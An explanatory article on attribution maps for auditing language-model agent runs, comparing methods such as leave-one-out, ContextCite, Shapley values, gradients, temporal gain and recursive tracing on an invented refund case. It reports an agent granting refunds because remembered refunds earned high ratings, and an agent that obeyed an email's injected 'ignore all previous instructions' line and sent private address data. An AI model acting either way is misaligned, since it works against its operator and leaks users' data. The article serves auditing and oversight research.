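# Using attribution maps to follow an AI agent's reasoning across a task

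## What an attribution map of an agent's run shows

An attribution map is a set of scores that estimate how much each part of the text available to a language model contributed to something the model wrote. Researchers developed these maps for single predictions, such as a label for an image or an answer to a prompt. They have since extended the method to agents, which are language models that work on a task over many steps, writing out reasoning, calling tools such as a search engine or a payment system, and reading what the tools return. A run, which many papers call a trajectory, is the full record of an agent's steps on one task. With a map for each step of a run, a reader can compare the steps and look for where the basis for the agent's actions changed.

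Much of the work on explaining agents looks for the faulty step in a run that went wrong. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this leaves out runs that raise no error but reach their result in a questionable way. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) observes that an auditor may also need to trace an action in a run that succeeded, for instance to check that the agent applied company policy or to find where a value in a transaction came from.

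Qian and colleagues illustrate the problem with a customer-service agent that issues a refund when a user asks for an update on a delayed shipment. No step counts as an error, and the customer may well be pleased. In their account, a stored memory of earlier refunds that had received high scores drove the action. The table simplifies the case and divides the run into components, which are single units such as a message, a thought or a tool result.

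| Component | Kind | Content | Who or what produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Instruction | Company policy | The company |
| C2 | User message | A question: where is my late parcel? | The user |
| C3 | Thought | "Look up the order" | The model |
| C4 | Tool call | Order lookup | The model |
| C5 | Tool result | "Delayed two days" | The lookup tool |
| C6 | Retrieved memory | Past refunds earned high ratings | The memory store |
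| C7 | Thought | Reasoning in favour of a refund | The model |
| C8 | Tool call | The refund | The model |

The case is only an illustration and has no measured scores, because it is not among the eight runs on which Qian and colleagues tried out their scoring method. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) observed similar behaviour in an experiment reported in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, which simulated 100 rounds of interaction between a service agent and its users. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating, after which it followed a rule of thumb that tied refunds to high ratings. When they tested models without memory, they observed no unsafe behaviour.

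Someone at the company has to find out why a question about a parcel led to a refund. C6 looks suspicious, but the parcel really was late, the policy in C1 may leave room for goodwill payments, and the agent might have refunded the customer without any memory. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading a finished transcript isn't enough to tell a cause from something that merely happened alongside it. The investigator needs a measurement, and the right one depends on how the run was produced.

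### How an agent generates a run

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words that the software represents as integers. Given all the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure. Because of this random choice, called sampling, the same text can have different continuations. For *Thought Anchors*, a study of written reasoning, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) chose ten mathematics problems that their model solved in 25 to 75 per cent of attempts, so that the same prompt sometimes led to the right answer and sometimes to a wrong one.

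The probabilities also make it possible to compute how likely a model was to write a particular piece of text. Let *c* be the context, meaning all the text the model can read when it generates a given step, and let *a* be the text it generated, made up of the tokens *a*₁ to *a*ₙ. The log-probability of *a* is a sum with one term per token:

log p(*a* | *c*) = log p(*a*₁ | *c*) + log p(*a*₂ | *c*, *a*₁) + … + log p(*a*ₙ | *c*, *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ₋₁)

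The log-probability is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more likely the text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the refund call C8 consisted of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. Their product is 0.36, and its natural logarithm is about −1.02. If removing the memory C6 from the context lowered the call's probability to 0.036, the log-probability would be about −3.32. The difference of 2.3 corresponds to a tenfold drop in probability and could serve as a score for C6.

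An agent is a model plus a program that calls it in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for Codex, OpenAI's software-writing agent. The program assembles a prompt from instructions, tool descriptions and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a request for a tool call. The program carries out any requested call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. Each prompt is therefore an exact prefix of the next. In the refund run, the context for C3 is C1 and C2, and the context for C8 is C1 to C7. The model's own thoughts stay in the context of every later step, along with the policy and the user's question.

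This growth has a limit because the model can take in only so much text. Bolin notes that an agent can reach that limit by making hundreds of tool calls in one turn. Codex then compacts the conversation by replacing the accumulated items with a shorter, partly encrypted list that represents them. If that happened between C6 and C7, a map for C7 could score the replacement but not the original memory. Codex also receives the model's reasoning as a summary with an encrypted block, so an outside auditor of such an agent may have only a summary of thoughts like C3 and C7.

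### From one heatmap to a map for each step

The oldest of these tools is the saliency map, which researchers used to explain classifiers. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on interpretability, defines an input's score as the size of the derivative of the model's output with respect to that input. A pixel or word gets a high score if a tiny change in it would change the output a lot. One map covers a classifier's single output, but generated text involves a prediction for every token, and for some time few attribution tools handled it well. *Inseq* (2023) introduced a Python library for attributing generated text, taking some of its methods from Captum, a general attribution library described in 2020. Captum added functions for language models in version 0.7.

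Captum's example prompt for these functions is about Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida, and ends with the words "His personal interests include". The target, which is the generated text to be explained, is a phrase about playing guitar, hiking and spending time with his family. The program removes the prompt's tokens one at a time and records how the probability of the target changes. Removing or replacing part of the context like this is called ablation. By default the program uses log-probabilities, according to the library's reference page, *LLM Attribution Classes*. The prompt has 18 tokens and the target has 15, so the result is a list of 18 scores for the whole target and a grid of 15 rows and 18 columns for its separate tokens, which the library can plot as a heatmap.

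The same demonstration shows that an attribution score always depends on a comparison. When the program replaces "Palm Coast" with "Seattle" instead of deleting it, Palm Coast favours "playing golf" and counts against "hiking". Another substitute city could give different scores. A score therefore applies only to the stated method, and two maps made with different methods may disagree.

*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines a run as an ordered sequence of components, τ = (*c*₁, …, *c*_T). One component, *c*_t, is the target, and every component before it is a candidate. An attribution method gives each candidate *c*_i a score, s(*c*_i; *c*_t, τ), and the scores rank the candidates. The paper contrasts this with ordinary attribution, which works on a single model input.

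The definition gives four maps for the refund run, because the model wrote four of the eight components. The map for C3 has two scores, C4's has three, C7's has six and C8's has seven. C5 and C6 appear as candidates in the maps for C7 and C8 but have no maps themselves, because a tool and a memory store supplied them. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) similarly distinguishes between turns from the user or system instructions, turns the model generates, and tool results, which an outside program produces in reply to the model's call.

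In Captum's heatmap for Dave, the prompt supplies the columns and the answer supplies the rows, so no text appears on both sides. In the run's four maps, by contrast, C3 is the target of one map and a candidate in the next three. Comparing the maps can also show changes that a single heatmap cannot. If the map for C4 put most of the weight on the user's question and the map for C7 put most of it on the memory, the agent's basis for acting would have shifted somewhere between the lookup and the thought about a refund. A map for C8 alone could easily miss this shift, because C7 already contains the argument for the refund and may receive nearly all the weight. Tang and colleagues consider this a general weakness of scoring a whole transcript once, since the model's own turns condense what came before them.

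Investigators can choose how finely to divide a run, and papers differ. Qian and colleagues treat a tool call and its result as two components, whereas Chen and colleagues merge them, which would make C4 and C5 one component. Investigators also need to choose the target carefully. In an example from Liu and colleagues, an airline agent cancels a booking. The decision to cancel rests on the governing policy and the customer's confirmation, while the booking number in the same call comes from the customer's original request. Scoring the refund call C8 as one block would likewise mix the reasons for the refund with the source of the order number.

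### Three questions about one refund

"Why did the agent issue the refund?" can mean at least three things. An investigator may want to know which text in the context made the refund call likely. To find out, the method keeps the exact wording of the call fixed and varies or inspects the context. The result is a ranking of C1 to C7, which is what an attribution map in the ordinary sense provides.

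The investigator may instead want to know which choice would have changed the outcome if the model had sampled it again. The target can't stay fixed in that case, because the investigator needs to see whether the refund happens at all. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) keeps every step before a chosen step as it was, resamples that step, and runs the agent forward many times. This gives an estimate of the change in the rate of bad outcomes, with an uncertainty interval.

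Neither procedure examines the model's internal computation. Between reading C1 to C7 and writing C8, the model computes many internal quantities, and researchers try to identify features among them, meaning internal patterns that correspond to something recognisable. To investigate which features carried the computation, researchers use attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another while the model produces one token. According to Bau Lab, attribution over the input indicates what the model used but not how the model processed it. Liu and colleagues likewise separate the basis of an action in the visible history from its causes in the model's internal computation.

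The answers can differ even in a run of eight components. Suppose the map for C8 gives by far the highest score to C7, the thought in favour of a refund. Someone then restores the run to the moment before C7 and samples that thought 100 times. If 95 of the new thoughts also lead to a refund, C7 was the immediate support for the refund call but hardly a turning point, because something earlier had almost decided the outcome. Removing C6 and resampling would test whether that something was the memory. If only 40 of the new thoughts lead to a refund, the sample drawn at C7 mattered a great deal. The map for C8 is compatible with both results, since it takes the wording of C7 as given. Neither result shows whether the model's computation at C8 relied on features related to ratings, on features related to late deliveries, or on little more than the conclusion it had just written.

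Bogdan and colleagues measured a divergence of this kind. They took 20 pieces of written reasoning from a model with about 14 billion parameters, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten problems. At every sentence, they interrupted the model and made it give a final answer immediately, 100 times, and recorded how far each sentence shifted the distribution of answers. Calculations mattered most by this measure. They then had the model generate each sentence again and continue reasoning to the end, also 100 times, and compared the final answers with those that followed the original sentence. By this second measure, plans and backtracking mattered more than calculations. Their explanation is that a calculation can be necessary for the answer and still follow almost inevitably from a plan several sentences earlier.

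The forced answer resembles an attribution score in that it measures what the text written so far supports, but it isn't strictly one. Ten mathematics problems and one fairly small model are also weak evidence that plans would outrank calculations in a customer-service agent. The disagreement between the two measures is the more useful result, because both were applied to the same sentences from the same model.

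Drawing a step again may not remove its idea from the run. *Thought Branches* (2025) reports that reasoning models often regenerate an idea after someone removes the sentence that contained it. A new version of C7 might open with an apology for the delay and bring up the refund two sentences later. The rate of refunds would then barely change, and the investigator could wrongly conclude that the refund idea in C7 had no effect. To learn what the idea contributed, the investigator would have to keep it out of the rest of the run.

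## Scoring what one step drew on

Several families of methods can produce the scores for a map of the refund call C8, and they differ in how much compute they need and what errors they typically make. Before choosing a method, the analyst decides how finely to divide the context, which part of the call to explain, and what to compare the call with. Any of these decisions can change the ranking.

### Units, targets and contrasts

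*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) lets the unit be anything from a word to a whole document, and mostly uses sentences. Small units show where in a long tool result the support lies, but there are more of them, so methods that test units one at a time become slower. Other methods score single tokens, so an investigator who wants one score per component must combine the token scores. A sum favours long components, while an average can hide one decisive line in a long tool result. Liu and colleagues divide the sum by the square root of the number of tokens. On average, this compromise ranked the correct source higher for two of the three models they used for scoring and lower for the third.

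The target can be the whole call or one part of it. For a part, Cohen-Wang and colleagues count only the probabilities of that part's tokens, given the context and whatever the model had already written. Suppose C8 consists of the refund tool's name followed by an order number taken from the lookup result, C5. In this invented example, deleting C5 lowers the log-probability of the tool name by 0.1 and of the order number by 7.0. Deleting C7, the thought in favour of a refund, lowers the tool name's log-probability by 4.2 and leaves the number's unchanged. A map of the whole call then scores C5 at 7.1 and C7 at 4.2, which makes the lookup look like the main reason for the refund. A map of the tool name alone scores C5 at 0.1 and C7 at 4.2.

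The remaining decision concerns the alternative. A plain log-probability compares the refund with everything else the model could have written, including an apology, a voucher and a misspelt tool name. The investigator usually has a narrower question, such as why the agent refunded the customer instead of reporting the delay. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, handle such questions with logits, the raw scores a model computes for each token before it converts them into probabilities:

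Δℓ = ℓ(target token) − ℓ(contrast token)

They divide this difference among the tokens of the context. A positive share favours the target and a negative share favours the contrast. Because Δℓ equals the log of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities, anything that raises both probabilities by the same factor cancels out. In one of their examples, a user asks a small model for a Shakespearean itinerary for Japan without any commas, and the model writes "In the land of thy golden halls" followed by a comma. The comma is the target and the word "and" is the contrast.

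Agent runs seldom offer such a clear pair of tokens to compare. Tan and colleagues collected 300 failures of a four-billion-parameter model on GAIA2, a benchmark of simulated assistant tasks, with an average input of about 12,400 tokens. They accepted a contrast token only if substituting it for the wrong token put the run back on course. They found no such token for 68 per cent of the failures, and only 17.0 per cent of the failures remained after all their checks. Their GAIA2 maps therefore cover only the minority of failures that depend on a single token. They suggest trying whole phrases and steps as units next, because some failures build up over several steps.

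The exact contrast may matter less than these strict conditions suggest when the alternatives all correct the same error. Tan and colleagues tried three other such contrast tokens on each of 12 failures, and an average of 7.51 of the ten highest-scoring tokens stayed the same. An investigator who compares the refund first with a status update and then with a voucher is asking two different questions, so the two maps could differ a good deal more.

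### Deleting parts of the context

The most direct score applies Captum's deletion procedure to whole components. It is the drop in the log-probability of the target *a* when one component is missing from the context *C*:

LOO(*c*ᵢ) = log p(*a* | *C*) − log p(*a* | *C* without *c*ᵢ)

This leave-one-out score requires one forward pass (one run of the model over the text) for the full context and another for each component removed. The seven components before the refund need eight passes, and a context of 2,000 sentences needs 2,001. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) reduces the computation with three shortcuts. It reuses the model's stored computations for the text before each deletion, which saves about half the work and leaves the scores unchanged. It scores whole paragraphs first, and then only the sentences in the highest-scoring ones. It also uses a small model to compute the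 scores for text that a large model of the same family wrote. Combining these shortcuts made the computation more than 300 times faster in some settings.

Leave-one-out goes wrong when two parts of the context contain the same evidence. Suppose the memory store had returned two notes instead of C6, both reporting that refunds had earned high ratings. The log-probabilities in the table are invented.

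| Notes in the context | Log-probability of choosing the refund tool |
|---|---|
| Both | −1.2 |
| Only the first | −1.3 |
| Only the second | −1.3 |
| Neither | −6.7 |

Each note has a leave-one-out score of 0.1, so a heatmap would show both as nearly irrelevant. But deleting both notes lowers the log-probability by 5.5, which makes the refund about 245 times less likely. Agent runs contain a lot of this repetition because thoughts restate tool results and later calls copy values from earlier ones.

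Repetition also undermines the shortcut of scoring paragraphs first, which works if a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel found a correlation of 0.97 between the two on Hotpot QA, a question-answering benchmark. But the two notes' separate scores add up to 0.2, while their joint score is 5.5. The result from this one benchmark is therefore weak support for using the shortcut on a run with a lot of repetition.

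ContextCite deletes many components at once. It describes each deletion pattern by a vector *v* with a 1 for every source it keeps and a 0 for every source it removes. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a number of patterns at random, so that each removes about half of the sources.
2. For each pattern, compute the probability *f*(*v*) that the model would write the original response.
3. Convert each probability to a logit, *g*(*v*) = log[*f*(*v*) / (1 − *f*(*v*))], which can take any value, whereas a probability has to stay between 0 and 1.
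4. Fit a linear formula, *w*₁*v*₁ + … + *w*_d*v*_d + *b*, that predicts *g*(*v*), and use the weights *w* as attribution scores.

The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalizes large weights and so pushes most of them to zero. This suits text in which a few sentences have most of the influence on the output, and it keeps the number of passes low. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, Cohen-Wang and colleagues needed 32 deletion patterns for a context of 98 sentences. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) reuses the procedure to score single tokens, and also reports that it can work with fewer deletion patterns than there are sources.

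Some of the random patterns remove both notes, so the method can detect what leave-one-out misses. Fitting the linear formula to all four combinations, without the penalty, gives each note a weight of about 2.9. But the formula still assumes that effects add up, and here they don't, so it predicts a refund probability of 0.63 when both notes are present, instead of the invented figure of 0.30. In the Antarctica example, the two most important sentences had nearly additive effects, and the fit was good. Random deletion also creates contexts that no agent would encounter, such as a tool result without the call that requested it, and the model's probabilities for such a text may be little evidence about the original run.

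Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Let *v*(*S*) be the target's log-probability when the context contains only the set *S* out of *n* components. The score of component *i* is its average contribution over all orders in which the components could arrive:

φᵢ = Σ over all *S* without *i* of [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

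Each note now receives 2.75, the average of 5.4 when it is added first and 0.1 when it is added second, and the two scores add up to the joint effect of 5.5. Calculating these values exactly is practical only for short runs, because seven components have 128 subsets and 23 have more than eight million. In practice, researchers estimate the values from a sample of subsets, as in KernelSHAP, one of the six methods that *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) compares. Sampling adds noise, and many of the subsets are as unnatural as ContextCite's random contexts. The notes also receive equal scores because their effects in the table are symmetric, so the scores can't show which note the model relied on when both were present.

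### Gradients and attention

Gradients avoid repeated deletion. A model represents each token by a list of numbers, its embedding, and one backward pass through the model computes how sensitive the output is to every number in every embedding. For token *i* with embedding *x*ᵢ, target *a* and contrast *b*, a common score is the size of that sensitivity:

score(*i*) = ‖ ∇ₓᵢ [ q(*a*) − q(*b*) ] ‖

Here *q* is the model's output for a token, and the double bars mean the sum of the absolute values of the entries (another version uses the square root of the sum of their squares). This score is never negative, so it can't distinguish text that favoured the refund from text that counted against it. Multiplying the gradient by the embedding, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives a score that can be positive or negative.

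Gradients describe the effect of tiny changes, whereas deleting a component is a large change. Like leave-one-out, gradients can miss redundant evidence, because when the context holds two copies of the same evidence, a slight change to one may barely affect the output. They can also highlight the wrong words. In the itinerary example, plain gradients were largest on words such as "Japan" and "Shakespearean". Tan and colleagues prefer layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output's score among the model's internal values layer by layer, using different rules for each type of layer. In the same example, this method gave more weight to "not allowed" and "commas". On 60 failures, masking the top-ranked tokens changed the model's choice after an average of 1.7 tokens with this method and 3.7 with plain gradients.

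The backward pass also needs a lot of memory. When Qian and colleagues tried gradient scores on their runs with a 70-billion-parameter model, the longer ones ran out of memory.

Attention weights require even less extra computation, because the model already calculates them. At each layer, several attention heads assign weights to the earlier tokens, and these weights determine how much information each head takes from each token. As a simple baseline, Cohen-Wang and colleagues average each token's weight over all heads and layers, then add up the averages within each source. A large weight shows that a head took information from a token, but later layers may not have used that information or may have cancelled it out. Models also give a lot of attention to the first token and to formatting markers regardless of what the text is about, an effect called an attention sink. These tokens dominated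 Tan and colleagues' relevance scores so much that the researchers excluded them before drawing heatmaps.

### Revealing the run one component at a time

None of these methods makes use of the order of events. Qian and colleagues do so in the first of their two stages. They reveal the run to the model one component at a time and record the log-probability of the final action *a* at each point:

ψᵢ = log p(*a* | *C*₁, …, *C*ᵢ)

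A component's temporal gain is the change it brings when it first appears, *g*ᵢ = ψᵢ − ψᵢ₋₁. The next table applies this to the name of the refund tool in C8, again with invented values.

| Last component revealed | ψᵢ | Gain gᵢ |
|---|---|---|
| C1, company policy | −14.0 | none |
| C2, question about the parcel | −12.5 | 1.5 |
| C3, thought: look up the order | −12.3 | 0.2 |
| C4, order lookup | −12.2 | 0.1 |
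| C5, result: delayed two days | −10.9 | 1.3 |
| C6, memory of well-rated refunds | −5.4 | 5.5 |
| C7, thought in favour of a refund | −1.2 | 4.2 |

The memory (C6) has the largest gain, ahead of the thought (C7) that argued for the refund. Leave-one-out would probably reverse this order. The two methods always agree on the last component before the action. Here that is C7, and deleting it leaves the context of ψ₆, so its leave-one-out score is also 4.2. The leave-one-out score for C6 depends on how likely the refund is when C7 is present and the memory isn't. If that log-probability were −1.6, C6 would score only 0.4. Temporal gain measures C6 before C7 is added, so the later thought can't lower its score.

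The gain is one of the contributions that a Shapley value averages, the one for the order in which the run actually happened. Computing it takes only one pass per component, but it misassigns credit when two components matter only in combination, because the later one receives the whole joint effect. If the policy in C1 allowed refunds for parcels at least two days late, the policy and the lookup result in C5 would together justify a refund, but C5 would receive all the gain from their combined effect. C1 has no gain at all, because there is no earlier value to subtract. A company that wants to know whether its policy governed the refund would therefore learn little from this ranking. The gain of 4.2 for C7 also doesn't show what C7 itself relied on, which would take recursive attribution to find.

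In the second stage, Qian and colleagues look inside a component with a high gain and score its sentences. They cut the context off at the end of that component, so when they score the sentences of C6, C7 is absent. Let *K* be this shortened context and *s* a sentence of the component:

Drop(*s*) = log p(*a* | *K*) − log p(*a* | *K* without *s*)

Hold(*s*) = log p(*a* | *s*) − log p(*a* | *K*)

Drop is high if the action becomes less likely without the sentence. Hold is high if the sentence alone supports the action nearly as well as the whole context does. The final score is their sum, in which the term for *K* cancels:

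Drop(*s*) + Hold(*s*) = log p(*a* | *s*) − log p(*a* | *K* without *s*)

The score therefore compares the sentence by itself with everything except the sentence. Suppose C6 contains two sentences, "Past refunds earned high ratings" and "Ratings stay on file for 90 days". With *K* at −5.4, say the log-probability is −10.7 without the first sentence and −11.0 with that sentence alone. Its Drop is 5.3, its Hold is −5.6 and its score is −0.3. If the corresponding figures for the second sentence are −5.5 and −15.5, its score is −10.0. Only the ranking is meaningful, and negative scores are expected because a lone sentence comes without the user's question or any description of the tools. Hold also partly protects against redundancy. If the memory contained the first sentence twice, Drop would be close to zero for both copies, but each copy alone would still support the refund better than the second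 sentence does.

Qian and colleagues tried the two stages on eight runs of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and used the same model to compute the scores. In one run, a family finance assistant had instructions to favour extreme frugality. The user reported that an expensive laptop had helped him earn $800, and the assistant later recommended a $1,000 chair. The user's report had the highest gain, and the sentence about the earnings ranked first within that report. In another run, an email contained an instruction to ignore all previous instructions and send private address data to a stranger. The agent complied, and the scores pointed to the email and then to the injected sentence.

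For a numerical test, five people marked the sentences most likely to have contributed to each action, and only sentences that all five had marked counted as correct. The sum of Drop and Hold placed a correct sentence first in 0.94 of cases, compared with 0.81 for both leave-one-out and ContextCite. These figures are 15/16 and 13/16, so if there were 16 cases, the difference comes from two of them. The test also covers only the second stage, since it starts from components that temporal gain had already selected and doesn't check whether that selection was right. Agreement among five readers shows that a sentence looks like a reason for the action, but the model might have acted on something else, and sentences that all five readers marked are probably the easy ones to find.

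### Conditioning the score on an auditor's question

A bigger test of temporal gain came later from A³Bench, which Liu and colleagues built around the auditor's question. The benchmark contains 1,396 questions about agents' actions in simulated customer service and in tests with planted malicious instructions. The questions are of four kinds: which policy rule governed an action, where a value in it came from, how an earlier failure led to it, and what led to an unsafe action. Each question has one annotated source, along with any later steps that carried the information to the action. GPT-5.6 proposed the annotations, and human reviewers checked them. The reviewers flagged 17.6 per cent of the questions because another source was also plausible, then settled on one answer for each, so the correct answers to these questions are partly a matter of convention.

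The scoring method of Liu and colleagues starts by turning the question into a contrast. For a question about where an order number came from, the alternative to the recorded action is to act without committing to that number. For a question about policy, it is to put off the action and continue to meet the policy's conditions. The method shows a small model the run, asks which action should come next, and offers the recorded action and the alternative as options A and B. It then repeats this with the labels swapped. The quantity *J* is the average difference between the logits for the recorded action and the alternative. With *e*ᵢ as the embedding of token *i*, each token receives the weight

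*w*ᵢ = ‖ ∇ₑᵢ *J* ‖ × exp(*R*ᵢ / *T*)

The first factor is the earlier gradient score. In the second, *R*ᵢ measures how similar the token's embedding is to those of the question's main words, and the constant *T* controls how much that similarity counts. The method adds up the weights within each component and divides by the square root of the component's length. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass, compared with about 41 forward passes per question for leave-one-out and 64 for ContextCite.

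Most of the evaluation used runs of GPT-4.1, whose weights are not public, so Liu and colleagues computed every score with small proxy models. The table shows the percentage of the 1,041 questions for which the annotated source ranked first.

| Proxy model | ContextCite | Leave-one-out | PrefixDelta | Question-based gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 42.4 | 45.2 | 25.9 | 37.8 |
| Granite 3.3-2B | 37.6 | 32.5 | 0.1 | 57.3 |
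| SmolLM3-3B | 36.9 | 34.3 | 6.5 | 53.5 |

PrefixDelta, by far the weakest method, is the temporal gain of Qian and colleagues. The appendix to A³Bench defines it as *g*ᵢ, the change in the action's log-likelihood when a unit is added to the preceding part of the run. The poor result doesn't contradict the earlier test, because that test never measured temporal gain on its own. The earlier test also used Llama-3.1-70B to score its own actions, whereas here models with two or three billion parameters scored the actions of GPT-4.1. Temporal gain doesn't take the auditor's question as input, so it gives the same ranking whether the auditor asks about the policy or the order number.

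This last handicap also applies to leave-one-out and ContextCite, which did far better, so temporal gain must have another problem. With the Granite model, it ranked the correct source first for only 0.1 per cent of the questions but in the top three for 42 per cent. An early message that makes any tool call much more likely, just by establishing the form of the conversation, would produce this pattern by taking first place almost every time. If that is the cause, an investigator could reduce the problem by scoring the difference in log-probability between two tool calls instead of the log-probability of one.

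With the Qwen model, the question-based gradient ranked the correct source first less often than leave-one-out did, but ranked it in the top five more often (84 per cent against 68). The complete system of Liu and colleagues therefore combines the three proxies. If all three rank the same component first, the system accepts it. This happened for 38 per cent of the questions, and the choice was correct in 77 per cent of those cases. Otherwise, a four-billion-parameter language model reads the run and picks from the proxies' top candidates.

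The combined system found the correct source for 64.5 per cent of the questions (95 per cent interval 61.2 to 67.8). Among the larger models that were given the whole run and asked directly for the source, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, at 60.4 per cent (57.3 to 63.6). The intervals overlap, so the combined system's lead is uncertain. GPT-5.6, which drafted the annotations, was not in the comparison.

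Performance varied far more between kinds of question. For policy questions, the system was right in 85.9 per cent of cases and Sonnet in 54.3 per cent. For questions about where a value came from, the system was right in only 36.5 per cent of cases and Sonnet in 67.7 per cent. In one such case, an agent found a customer's ZIP code in an old order at step 12 and used it in an address change at step 17, and the system wrongly named step 17 as the source. Gradients and word similarity both measure how relevant a passage is, not which of two passages came first. For now, an auditor who wants to know where the order number in C8 came from would do better to ask a large language model or search the run for the number's first occurrence.

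Liu and colleagues also tested whether the ranking depends on the question. On 40 runs, they kept the run and the action fixed and changed only the question. They measured the mean reciprocal rank, which averages scores of 1 when the correct source ranks first, 1/2 when it ranks second, 1/3 when it ranks third, and so on. The original question averaged 0.671, and a neutral question that asked only for the source of the action averaged 0.510. A question about a different aspect of the same action averaged 0.355 against the original question's correct source but 0.695 against its own, so the ranking had changed to suit the new question.

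Part of this method works like a text search, which would also return different passages for different questions. The similarity factor compares the words of the question with the words of the run and does not use the action. Most of the improvement came from replacing the log-probability of the action with the question-based contrast, which raised the mean reciprocal rank by 0.09 to 0.13. Adding the similarity factor raised it by a further 0.005 to 0.07.

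### What a proxy model's scores measure

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel judged their proxies by how closely a smaller model's scores matched the large model's own leave-one-out scores. On examples from Hotpot QA, the scores of models with one to eight billion parameters closely matched those of a 70-billion-parameter model of the same family. A proxy in this sense estimates what influenced the model that wrote the text, and at best its scores can only match that model's own.

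On A³Bench, some proxies did better than the acting model. For 255 questions the agent was Qwen3.5-9B, whose weights are public, so Liu and colleagues could also compute the scores with it. Two Granite models from a different family ranked the annotated sources higher than Qwen3.5-9B did, though they were much less likely to generate the same action when put in its position.

This result is easier to understand given how the annotations were made. Reviewers read the run and agreed on the passage that a given aspect of the action rests on, without measuring the acting model, Qwen3.5-9B. A proxy can find that passage by reading the run well, even if it would often have acted differently. If the annotations had recorded what influenced Qwen, the result would be strange, because such a proxy should be a poor guide to why Qwen acted as it did. Gradient scores are also noisy, and the noise may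 be worse in Qwen3.5-9B than in the Granite models.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish contributive attribution, which identifies the text that caused a model to write something, from corroborative attribution, which identifies text that supports what it wrote. If a model misreads a sentence and makes a false statement, the sentence contributed to the statement but doesn't support it. A³Bench mostly rewards something close to the corroborative kind. The five readers' markings in the test by Qian and colleagues have a similar bias, even though Drop and Hold are measured on the acting model itself.

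In the refund run, the two kinds of attribution could lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose C1 contains a clause that permits goodwill refunds, but the agent ignored it and followed the memory of high ratings. If a good proxy were asked which policy rule governed the refund, it would point to the clause, and a benchmark of this type would mark the answer as correct. The company would know that its policy allowed the refund, but it might wrongly conclude that the agent had applied the policy. To find out whether the clause affected the decision, someone would have to delete or change it and measure how the acting model's probability of a refund changes.

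## Tracing influence back through several steps

When a map gives the thought C7 most of the credit for the refund call C8, the investigator still needs to find what led to C7, because the model wrote that too. Flat attribution, which scores the whole context once for a single target, often fails to find this earlier influence. Once an agent has restated a source in its own words, later steps can rely on the restatement, which then gets the credit while the source gets very little. Tang and colleagues call this failure provenance collapse.

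Leave-one-out and attention scores correctly identify direct support, but they can explain one piece of the agent's output by another. Leave-one-out is prone to this because it deletes the memory C6 but leaves C7 in place. Attention has the same problem because the model may attend very little to the memory when it writes the call.

In an airline conversation that Tang and colleagues describe, an agent told a customer in turn 28 that "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". The claim came from turn 24, where the agent had worked out that the customer was eligible. It had combined the customer's health reason, given in turn 23, with an insurance field in a record that a tool had returned in turn 9. The agent could look up the record because the customer had supplied a user ID in turn 3. Flat attribution gave its highest score to turn 27, a tool result that confirmed the cancellation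 but contained nothing about eligibility for insurance, so it could not be used to check the claim.

### How Tokengeist builds a trace

Recursive attribution repeats the scoring on each influential step that the model wrote, until it reaches text from outside the model. Tokengeist does this for whole turns of a conversation and can use most single-step scores as its building block. It works as follows:

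1. Score every sentence before the target, and give each earlier turn the score of its best sentence.
2. Keep the three turns with the highest scores.
3. If a turn came from the user or the system instructions, stop there.
4. If it is a tool result, link it to the assistant turn that made the call, and continue from that call.
5. If it is an assistant turn, make its whole text the new target and return to step 1, using only what came before it.
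6. Stop after eight links at most. Then, at each turn, delete every link that scores less than 85 per cent of the strongest link from that turn.

Step 4 needs no scoring, because the log shows which call requested each result. In the airline case, this lets a trace go from the record in turn 9 to the user ID in turn 3. If two routes lead to the same turn, the program joins them there, so the trace is a graph.

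The pruning in step 6 prevents a large loss of accuracy when the trace follows several parents per turn. Tang and colleagues compared the links in each trace with a reference graph, using conversations set aside for tuning. They measured accuracy with F1, which is high only if most of the predicted links are correct and the trace includes most of the correct links. Without pruning, F1 fell from 0.729 with one parent per turn to 0.490 with three. With pruning, the extra parents raised F1 by about 0.01. Following a single chain therefore provides most of the accuracy on these conversations.

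### Multiplying shares along a path

An investigator may also want to know how much each source contributed. Suppose the scores for C8 and C7 are shares that add up to 1, with the invented values below. C3 and C4 have shares of zero.

| Component | Share in the map for C8 | Share in the map for C7 | Contribution through C7 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C7, thought in favour of a refund | 0.62 | – | – | passed back |
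| C6, memory of well-rated refunds | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.62 × 0.70 = 0.434 | 0.634 |
| C5, result: delayed two days | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.62 × 0.15 = 0.093 | 0.173 |
| C2, question about the parcel | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.62 × 0.10 = 0.062 | 0.132 |
| C1, company policy | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 × 0.05 = 0.031 | 0.061 |

The memory's share of the credit rises from a fifth to almost two thirds. The shares still add up to 1 because the calculation passes all of C7's share back to other components.

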